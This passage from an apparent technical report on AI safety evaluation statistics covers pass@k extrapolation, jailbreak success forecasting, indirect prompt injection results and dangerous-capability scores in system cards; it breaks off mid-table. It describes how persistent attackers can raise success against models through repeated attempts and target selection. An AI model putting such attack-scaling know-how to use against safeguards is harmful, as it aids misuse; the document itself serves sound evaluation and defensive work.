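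They instead assume that success probabilities $p$ across tasks follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. They choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes and failures most likely, then average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution. Twenty failures in a row are evidence that $p$ is low, but do not imply that it is zero.

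Kazdan and colleagues also give extra attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine pass@k when $k$ is large. They checked their predictions on math problems, programming problems and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts at each. Their method came closest to the measured values, while an earlier Beta fit by Schaeffer and colleagues was consistently too low at large $k$. On the real data, they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra attempts at hard tasks.

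Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same distribution to attacks. Their method, called SABER, uses the fact that under a Beta distribution the share of requests still resisted after $N$ attempts falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $R(n)$ is the resisted share after $n$ attempts, then

$$R(N) \approx R(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

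For example, if a model resists 60% of requests through 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.3$, it will resist about 30% through 1,000. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when $\alpha$ is small, although they say it grows quickly. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very unlikely to be answered on any one attempt.

In tests on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut, but nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points. The formula relies mainly on the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, so the forecast can still be accurate when the distribution fits poorly elsewhere.

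SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In three cases, it used 200 attempts per request to predict when the success rate would reach 95%. It predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt per request but a higher one after fifteen.

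### Measuring rare answers directly

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the need to extrapolate by measuring small probabilities more efficiently. They first gave five models 313 harmful requests in plain wording and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature zero, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

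An AI judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. With 10,000 samples per request, even rare false alarms could inflate the larger figures, just as false passes inflate pass@k. The 74.0% is therefore hard to interpret without checking the answers the judge flagged.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered model gives answer $x$, $p(x)$ is the original model's probability, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

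$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's probability of giving one of them is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from each model, an evaluator would see about 100 harmful answers from the altered model but probably none from the original.

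The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on open models. It may also miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives, which would usually make the estimate too low.

A precise estimate for one query doesn't show how the model will behave in use. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore combine estimates for many queries with extreme value theory to forecast the risk from new ones, but rare kinds of query are again a problem for this forecast.

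### Impossible or merely very unlikely

None of these methods lets an evaluator use $n$ ordinary attempts to distinguish a success probability of zero from one far below $1/n$, as with the problems that Yang's trained models never solved. The difference matters in use, because a model with a one in 100,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt will nearly always fail 1,000 times in a row but will almost certainly succeed at least once in a million attempts.

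In tests by Brown and colleagues, eight Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, which does not show whether they would have solved any with more attempts. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% because the answer key for one problem was wrong. More attempts at such a problem can raise the score only by producing the key's wrong answer.

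A Beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the fitted curve always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, the real curve will stop at 90%. For success rates below $1/n$, the fit assumes that the hardest tasks continue the pattern of the easier ones. Larger samples can test that assumption only down to their own limit, about one in 10,000 in the data that Kazdan and colleagues used.

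Exact token probabilities and importance sampling can measure lower probabilities, but neither removes the need to extrapolate to new queries. For the highest elicitation probability, the largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues tested was from 100 queries to 90,000, almost three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would span six orders of magnitude.

### Safety scores for persistent attackers

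Developers have begun to account for the number of attempts in their safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. The model counts as robust only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. The attacker's success rate is therefore pass@n, and the model's score is $1 - \text{pass@}n$.

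OpenAI reports an average per query for a different test, which covers indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to redirect an agent that reads it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the queries, up from 96.23%. If every query independently had the same 0.21% chance of getting through, the model would resist 100 in a row 81% of the time and 1,000 in a row 12% of the time. At 96.23%, it would resist 100 in a row about 2% of the time.

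The true figures could be much higher if some of an attacker's targets are easier to reach than others. Here are four imaginary models that all resist 99.79% of single attempts:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Targets safe after 100 attempts | Targets safe after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% on every target | 81% | 12% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and mean 0.21% | 89% | 73% |
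| 2.1% on a tenth of the targets, 0 on the rest | 91% | 90% |
| 21% on a hundredth of the targets, 0 on the rest | 99% | 99% |

The average of $(1-p)^n$ is lowest when every target has the same $p$, so for independent attempts the first row is the worst case. The average per query can't show which row is closest to the real model. To find out, an evaluator has to attack each target repeatedly and record its results separately.

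Even then, the right row depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one particular target will fail if it is among the safe ones. Someone who will settle for any success can pick a new target at random for each attempt, so each attempt has the same average 0.21% chance of success. That gives a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000, whichever row describes the model. Attackers who learn which targets are weak can do better.

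The card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, using 1,810 prompt injections from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The 8.5% figure is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. This result doesn't conflict with that of OpenAI's own test, which used different attacks.

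OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on that product, those safeguards could detect any one of them.

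## What developers' dangerous-capability reports show

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes attack tests, which measure how well the model resists misuse, and capability tests, which measure how much it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Based on the capability tests, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level of its safety framework for cybersecurity and at the lower High level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI treats the capability scores as lower bounds because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer attempts might raise them.

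A score can be a lower bound in that sense and still overstate how often the model succeeds in a single attempt. Some tests in the card give credit for any success in several attempts, and one uses the better result from two versions of the model, so luck affects their scores by different amounts.

### Full credit for one success in five

ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running any program the attacker likes). OpenAI pools five attempts at each vulnerability. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the model gets full credit for that vulnerability. Otherwise, its score is the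 share of the 16 signs that appeared in at least one attempt.

For complete exploits, pooling the five attempts gives pass@5. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every vulnerability would earn full credit on 83% of them, plus partial credit on the rest. Pooling can also give more partial credit than any single attempt earned, but probably not much more, because the later signs of progress mostly build on the earlier ones.

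OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. If Sol's credit came only from complete exploits, its score could mean it exploited the same vulnerabilities every time, or that it had a 26% chance on every attempt at every vulnerability. A perfect score is less likely to come from luck. A model with a 50% chance per attempt would get full credit on all 41 vulnerabilities about 27% of the time, and a model with a 30% chance would do so about once in 1,900 tests. Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so it is probably reliable on these tasks.

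An attacker could pick out the successful attempt in the same way, because it is obvious when an exploit has run. Memorization is a bigger worry than luck here. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different published one, and broke in through that. OpenAI thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the scores. Averaging the attempts wouldn't remove this effect, because the model can draw on that exposure in every attempt.

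OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. With 20 vulnerabilities, the share exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%, so these scores must average over attempts or include partial credit. The benchmark also held Sol back by stopping each attempt after 300 turns. With looser limits Sol scored 11.5%, which cut the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's from 7.1 to 3.4 with no change in Astra.

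Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 of 100% on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges. Repeated sampling can't inflate a score when every attempt succeeds. But a test that a model always passes can't show how much more the model could do, so developers have to rely on harder tests and expert judgement.

### SRE-Bench with one attempt and with four

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. It has 262 tasks, and the model solves a task only if it meets all six of the task's objectives. OpenAI ran four independent trials:

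| | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

The card's pass@4 figure appears to be pass@4 in the usual sense, the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts. The announcement says that Astra solved 99.2% of tasks "within four attempts". The card describes the figure as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which, read literally, could mean the highest overall score among four complete runs of the benchmark, or best-of-n over runs. However, a run of 262 tasks with an average of 55.9% has a standard error of at most 3.1 points, so the best of four runs would average about 59% at most, too low to match the reported figure.

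If every task were equally hard for Sol, its pass@4 would be

$$1-(1-0.559)^4 = 96.2\%.$$

The actual figure is 27 points lower, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. The simplest model that fits has a share $w$ of tasks that Sol solves with probability $q$ and a remainder that it never solves:

$$wq = 0.559, \qquad w\left[1-(1-q)^4\right] = 0.687.$$

The solution is $w = 0.69$ and $q = 0.81$. Sol behaves like a model that succeeds on about four in five attempts at 69% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

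Simple counting leads to a similar conclusion without assuming two groups. Sol's pass@1 of 55.9% matches 586 successes in 1,048 attempts but no whole number of tasks out of 262, which suggests that it is the average over the same four trials. Its pass@4 of 68.7% is 180 tasks. So Sol succeeded on an average of 3.3 out of four attempts at each task it solved at least once, compared with 3.5 for Astra. At most 44 of Sol's 180 tasks could have been solved only once, and under the two-group model the number is about four. Lucky single successes therefore account for little of Sol's pass@4.

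Two figures aren't enough to determine how Sol would score with many more attempts. Under the two-group model, Sol's score never exceeds 69%, but under a Beta distribution fitted to the same two figures, it would reach about 85% after 100 attempts.

Astra's lead over Sol is nearly the same whether both models get one attempt (32.1 points) or four (30.5 points). Comparing Astra's pass@4 with Sol's pass@1 would inflate the lead to 43.3 points. The ratio of their failure rates is much less stable. Astra fails about a quarter as often as Sol on single attempts, but after four attempts it has 2 unsolved tasks and Sol has 82.

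I would worry more about the choice of tasks than about the attempts.

The 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, compiled with different settings and protections. If a model tended to do equally well or badly on every version of a program, Sol's 55.9% would have a standard error of about 11 points as an estimate of its score on other programs. The standard error would be about 3 points if all 262 tasks were independent.

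### Challenges solved at least once

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive hacking abilities of AI models, evaluated Astra for OpenAI before release. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives both a count of scenarios solved at least once and an average success rate. OpenAI's card adds the count for Sol:

| | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on the solved scenarios |
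|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |

The last column, which is the average rate divided by the share solved, shows that Astra's nine successes were mostly repeatable. The "9 of 10" count alone couldn't show this, because more attempts can only raise the count and Irregular doesn't state how many it made. If ten scenarios each had a 27% chance of being solved per attempt, about five would be solved after two attempts each, seven after four and nearly ten after ten.

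Irregular's Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks in three areas. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in two of the areas but only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection), so both unsolved challenges must be in evasion. Sol averaged 51% in evasion. The average success rate matters more than the number of challenges solved at least once for an attacker who has to stay hidden on the first try.

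FrontierCyber, the largest of the three suites, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tells evaluators in an example protocol to check that models do better on easier tasks. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones probably means that Irregular's difficulty predictions were wrong. Success on very hard tasks can also be a sign of lucky guessing, but a model can't produce a working exploit by guessing.

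Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. This is weak evidence of inability unless the models made several attempts at each challenge. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would fail all seven 48% of the time with one attempt at each, and 5% of the time with four.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts did. They let Astra work on a browser with up to 64 subagents and no expert hints. After 29 hours it had an exploit for a build that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. These demonstrations are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a success probability as low as 5%. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a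 model *can* do in many hardened systems, so the number of different targets matters more than the success rate on any one.

### The best version, but the average attempt

METR advises evaluators who have several fine-tuned versions of a model, or several versions of its agent software, to use the one that performs best. It reasons that a thief, an employee or anyone who downloads the weights could modify the model, and that users of a public model will try many approaches, some of which may work better than the evaluator's. A developer might also have tuned one version to fail the particular tasks in the test.

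These are good reasons to want to know the true ability of the best version, but the highest measured score tends to overstate it because of the winner's curse. METR tunes on development tasks and scores on separate test tasks, which avoids this bias if the evaluator also uses the development tasks to pick the version. METR treats a development score much higher than the test score as a sign of overfitting.

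Repeated attempts get different treatment. METR's example protocol averages them to get a success rate for each task, then averages the tasks within each of seven levels of difficulty. Each level covers tasks that take people four times as long as the level before. The sum of the seven success rates, $L$, converts to a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

One of METR's example models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of attempts at the first five levels and never at the last two. These rates give an $L$ of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If an evaluator instead counted a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeded, $L$ would be 4.38 and the horizon 7.2 hours, assuming the tasks within a level were equally hard. A safety threshold expressed as a horizon is therefore ambiguous unless the scoring rule is also specified.

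METR also lets evaluators repeat the whole test until a 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, if they correct for stopping early. When a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, checking once gives a 2.5% chance of finding the interval entirely below it, but checking five times without the correction raises that chance to about 7%.

Reruns can also introduce luck. METR distinguishes real failures from spurious ones, such as a crash or a refusal, and lets evaluators fix a spurious failure and rerun the task. Because only failures are rerun, on a task with $p = 0.3$, rerunning a fifth of them would raise the expected score to 34%, and rerunning all of them would raise it to 51%, the same as pass@2. METR describes its elicitation guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

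### Small selections in OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tested Astra and a version trained not to refuse on predicting how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. Astra scored 0.40 and the other version scored 0.35, and the card's table reports the higher score. If the two are equally good, their average of 0.375 is the better estimate, so reporting the higher score added 0.025. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.60, so this didn't change the conclusion.

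Astra's margin below the threshold was smaller on another biology test. The model receives 5,000 protein sequences from the shells of a virus used in gene therapy, with measurements of how well each shell packages DNA, and must rank 1,100 others. Astra's rank correlation with the true order was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. Someone with the same 5,000 measurements could run the model many times, hold some measurements back, and keep the predictor that did best on them, all without seeing the answers. If 0.528 is typical and the true quality of attempts has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten would average about 0.605, just above the threshold. An average over attempts could therefore understate what a user who runs the model many times would get.

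In MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning competitions, the agent may make up to three submissions and see how each scores on the test set. If it simply kept the highest-scoring of three equally good submissions, its score would be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. A user without the test answers couldn't choose a submission this way.

The scores in OpenAI's announcement are also the highest at any reasoning-effort setting. Users can choose the setting too, so any real advantage is available to them. Reporting the highest score also rewards luck, but the effect is small on a large benchmark. With four attempts at each of SRE-Bench's 262 tasks, choosing the highest score among five equally good settings would add only about 1 point to either model's pass@1.

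The largest adjustment in the card is for refusals, not sampling luck. Astra declines many biology questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, this raises the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. The figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered. That is also above the threshold, although the questions it refused may have been harder.

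### Experts' scores are order statistics too

OpenAI sets several of its biology thresholds at the 80th-percentile expert score, which 80% of experts fall below. It has to estimate that score from a small group. On TroubleshootingBench, where the task is to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, the 36.4% threshold is based on the scores of 12 experts with PhDs.

The uncertainty in such a threshold follows from counting. Each expert drawn at random has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile. The true value lies between the seventh-lowest and the highest of the 12 scores whenever between 7 and 11 of the experts fall below it, which has probability

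$$\sum_{i=7}^{11}\binom{12}{i}\,0.8^i\,0.2^{12-i} = 0.91.$$

So all that the 12 scores establish with 91% confidence is that the true 80th percentile is somewhere between the sixth-best expert and the best. There is a 7% chance that it is higher than any of them scored. The same calculation for two other tests gives:

| Test | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Where the true 80th percentile lies |
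|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 6th-best expert to best (91% confidence) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 8th-best to best (96%) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 13th-best to 3rd-best (97%) |

How much this matters depends on how widely the experts' scores varied. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold from 12 experts would have a standard error of about 4 points, so Astra's 12-point lead on TroubleshootingBench would be convincing but a 3-point lead would not. The calculation also assumes that the experts are a random sample of their profession, which may not be true of people who agree to take such a test.

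A percentile of expert scores estimates a fixed value, but the best expert's score rises on average as the evaluator recruits more people. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 experts averages 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 36 averages 2.1.

### Comparing a model with the best expert

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments in AI research, with the best expert as the baseline. The participant, human or model, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. The score compares how much computing time the participant and the baseline need to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much as the baseline gets a multiplier of 2.

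Twenty-four experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each. The baseline for each task is the best human result, so it is the best of about three people. Each model makes six runs per task, and its multiplier averages over them instead of taking the best, which favours the humans. Suppose experts' efficiency typically varies by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The best of three would then be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and a model exactly as good as a typical expert would get a multiplier of 0.56.

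Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer of 20 models, reached 2.30 despite this handicap, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of that width comes from differences between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven because it refused one. The interval treats the expert baseline as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from which experts happened to be recruited. Singling out the highest of 20 scores would normally exaggerate the top model's lead, but that effect is limited here because the models share the same tasks and Jaffe and Sherburn find that their errors are highly correlated.

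A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt $9,123, enough for about 32 model runs. For less than the price of one expert attempt, a user could therefore start several runs and keep the one with the best validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with up to three runs and reported the chosen run's score on separate test data, so the gain they measured is one that users could get in practice.

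The transcripts also show that the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Methods that estimate too low

Pooled attempts and best versions raise scores, but some ways of measuring rare successes lower them. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two such methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method splits a long task into stages, measures the success rate at each stage, and multiplies the rates. In "expert best-of-N", a person picks the most promising of N suggestions from the model as it works, and the evaluator discounts the result to account for this help.

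*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates from the milestone method and expert best-of-N with the success rates of agents working alone. Both methods gave less noisy estimates than counting successes, but the milestone method underestimated the success rate on many tasks and expert best-of-N underestimated it on all of them.

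The milestone method can miss successes because an agent may skip a stage or reach the goal by a route that the evaluator didn't plan for. Expert best-of-N can also underestimate success if the evaluator discounts too heavily for the expert's help. Suppose a person chooses among ten suggestions at each of three steps, and the evaluator assumes that the model alone would have made each choice one time in ten. The estimated success rate is then one in 1,000. If five of the ten suggestions would have worked at each step, the true rate is one in eight. An attacker with ten attempts would then succeed about 74% of the time, compared with an estimated 1%.

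## How to report gains and test safety thresholds

OpenAI's description of Astra's pass@4 on SRE-Bench could be read in two ways, and a reader had to work backwards from the percentages to find the right one. Reporting the number of successes on each task would have removed the ambiguity. Much of good reporting consists of publishing figures like these, which the evaluator already has. Deciding what a score means for a safety threshold is harder, because any decision rule will sometimes flag a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

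### Name the selection and who could make it

A report should state what the evaluator selected (an attempt, an answer, a configuration or a model), what information the selection used, and whether a user or attacker would have that information. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an attacker could achieve a "best of ten" result or whether doing so requires the answer key.

The number of attempts, $k$, should come from the threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the AI developers in that industry group, recommends matching elicitation to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Money sets one limit on $k$. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 200 attempts at $50 each. Detection may set a much lower one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure gets the attacker locked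 out with probability $d$, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $d = 10\%$, this is 34%, about the same as eight attempts with no risk of detection. Pass@200 would be almost 100%, so an evaluator who set $k$ from the budget alone would greatly overstate the danger.

This rule requires someone to guess the attacker's budget and how alert the defenders are, and two careful evaluators may guess differently. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the whole pass@k curve, so that readers who assume a different attacker can look up the result for their own $k$.

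### Publish the counts behind the curve

The most useful table in an evaluation report lists the number of successes $c$ in $n$ attempts for each task. Readers can use it to calculate pass@1, pass@k for any $k$ up to $n$, pass^k, Cover@τ and their error bars. Any summary that includes the pass@k curve should also give pass@1 beside it, to indicate how reliably the model succeeds.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft guide, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says the draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims limited to what the benchmark covers, and suggests publishing results for individual test items. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add reporting of how much results vary between runs of the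 same task. The Princeton researchers, who run every task five times, point out that a company can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that move from task to task.

Publishing results for each task can be a security risk because it might show attackers which attacks work. An evaluator can instead publish how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on. Readers can still calculate pass@k and its error bars from these counts without learning which tasks the model solved, but they can't compare two models task by task.

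The report must also state what its error bar covers. If success probabilities vary across $T$ tasks with variance $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, the average success rate has variance

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}\right)$$

as an estimate for similar tasks in general, as Milletarì and Kundu derive. As an estimate for the benchmark's own tasks, only the second term counts. Take 100 tasks with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks. With five attempts at each, the standard error is 1.8 points for those tasks and 3.5 points for similar ones. With 100 attempts at each, it falls to 0.4 points for those tasks but only to 3.0 for similar ones. A threshold that concerns a whole class of attacks needs the larger figure. Even that figure assumes that the tasks represent the class, and Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts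 can't correct an unrepresentative mix.

In another report, AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate this broader accuracy. The method also estimates each item's difficulty and measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but the evaluator has to accept the statistical model's assumptions.

### Give both sides the same budget

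Two identical systems can appear far apart if the evaluator works harder on one of them:

| Comparison of identical systems | Older | Newer | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt against ten, p = 0.1 on every task | 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| One prompt against the best of ten, true accuracy 50%, 100 tasks, independent errors | 50% | 57.7% | 7.7 points |
| Ten attempts each, p = 0.1 on every task | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

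On new tasks, the first gap would remain, but the second would disappear on average.

The same number of attempts may cost more with one model than with another. Suppose an older model solves a task 10% of the time at $1 per attempt, and a newer one solves it 30% of the time at $5 per attempt. With one attempt each, the newer model is three times as likely to succeed. With $5 each, the older model gets five attempts and succeeds 41% of the time, against 30% for the newer one. An attacker who is short of money would choose the older model, while one who gets a single try before the defenders react would choose the newer one. A report on uplift should therefore compare the models both at equal attempts and at equal spending.

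The two models should also get equal search effort, but not necessarily the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that evaluators learn little about what a model can do from a badly suited prompt. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the new model should try twenty on the old one, then score each model with its best prompt on the same new tasks. Sharing tasks makes the comparison more precise. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 7.1 if each model had its own tasks. The main difficulty is rerunning old models, which a developer may have retired.

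Comparisons of people with and without AI need the same care about time, attempts and selection. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the question as how much risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, and recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately. It cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. That ratio would raise a success rate of 5% to 20%, or one of 50% to 82%, so a report should give the success rates of both groups. The outcome measured also matters. A trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing several stages of laboratory work.

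NIST opened a draft guide to such studies for comment on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the deadline as 22 February.

### Rescore the winner and count the losers

An evaluator who picks a configuration by its score should rerun it on held-out tasks and report the second score as its estimated performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing the tasks into an exploratory set of two to five tasks, a tuning set of 70% to 80% and a final set of 20% to 30%.

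That split suits a large benchmark but works poorly for testing a threshold with 100 tasks. A score on a final set of 25 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so its 95% interval would be about 40 points wide. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute sizes matter more. Choosing on 25 tasks and scoring on 75 would reduce the standard error to 5.8 points but make the choice less reliable. Hu and Tang's results suggest that this loss of reliability can be small.

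If no tasks are left for a held-out test, the evaluator can correct the winning score with the leaderboard bootstrap or shrinkage, and should publish the corrected and uncorrected scores together. These corrections require no extra attempts, but they rely on assumptions that a held-out test doesn't need.

Readers need to know how many configurations the evaluator tried, whether or not they trust the correction. The network asks for a record of the settings tried and discarded, with the reasons for the final choice. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and agree on their plan before testing, as best practice. An automatic log makes it easy to keep count, but deciding what to count is harder. A prompt abandoned after three tasks was still a candidate if a good result on those three would have kept it under consideration. Counting such prompts as full candidates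 would overstate how much luck contributed, so it is better to publish the log than a single number.

The guessing baseline should have the same number of attempts and configurations as the model. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline is the best score among several random guessers. For hacking tasks, a better baseline is an existing scanner or script given the same number of tries. UK AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments includes an appropriate baseline. Building such a baseline takes expert time, but without one, readers can't tell how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

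According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A winning score that still contains selection luck will tend to fail on reproducibility, because a second run on new tasks should score lower. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for comparing a score with a threshold.

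### False alarms

A threshold test produces a false alarm when it flags a model whose true ability is below the threshold, and a miss when it clears a model whose true ability is above it.

Repeating a test and treating any single alarm as a positive result makes false alarms common. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five runs is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. For ten runs it is 40%. Ten runs might be ten agent setups, or one test at ten points in training. Runs that share tasks have correlated errors, which makes the chance lower.

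The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of runs. With ten runs, each may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The stricter rate also causes more misses, which can make the correction a bad choice when the capability is dangerous. Suppose a model is truly three standard errors above the threshold, and the test raises an alarm only when a score is significantly above it. A single run would miss the model 9% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate and 34% of the time at 0.5%.

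### How many failures it takes to rule something out

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, turn the usual test around. They start from the assumption that the model succeeds at least as often as some unacceptable rate $p_0$, and ask what evidence would justify rejecting it. After $c$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, an exact test clears the model at 95% confidence if

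$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p_0^i(1-p_0)^{n-i}\le 0.05.$$

If all $n$ attempts fail, we can rule out a success probability of $p_0$ or higher with 95% confidence when $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$. Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success probability of up to 26%. Ruling out 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations used too few attempts to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

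Demanding no successes at all will often flag a model that is well below the threshold. With $p_0 = 5\%$, a model with a true success probability of 1% gets through 59 attempts without a success only 55% of the time. An evaluator can allow a few successes in exchange for more attempts:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to exclude 5% | Chance of clearing a model with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
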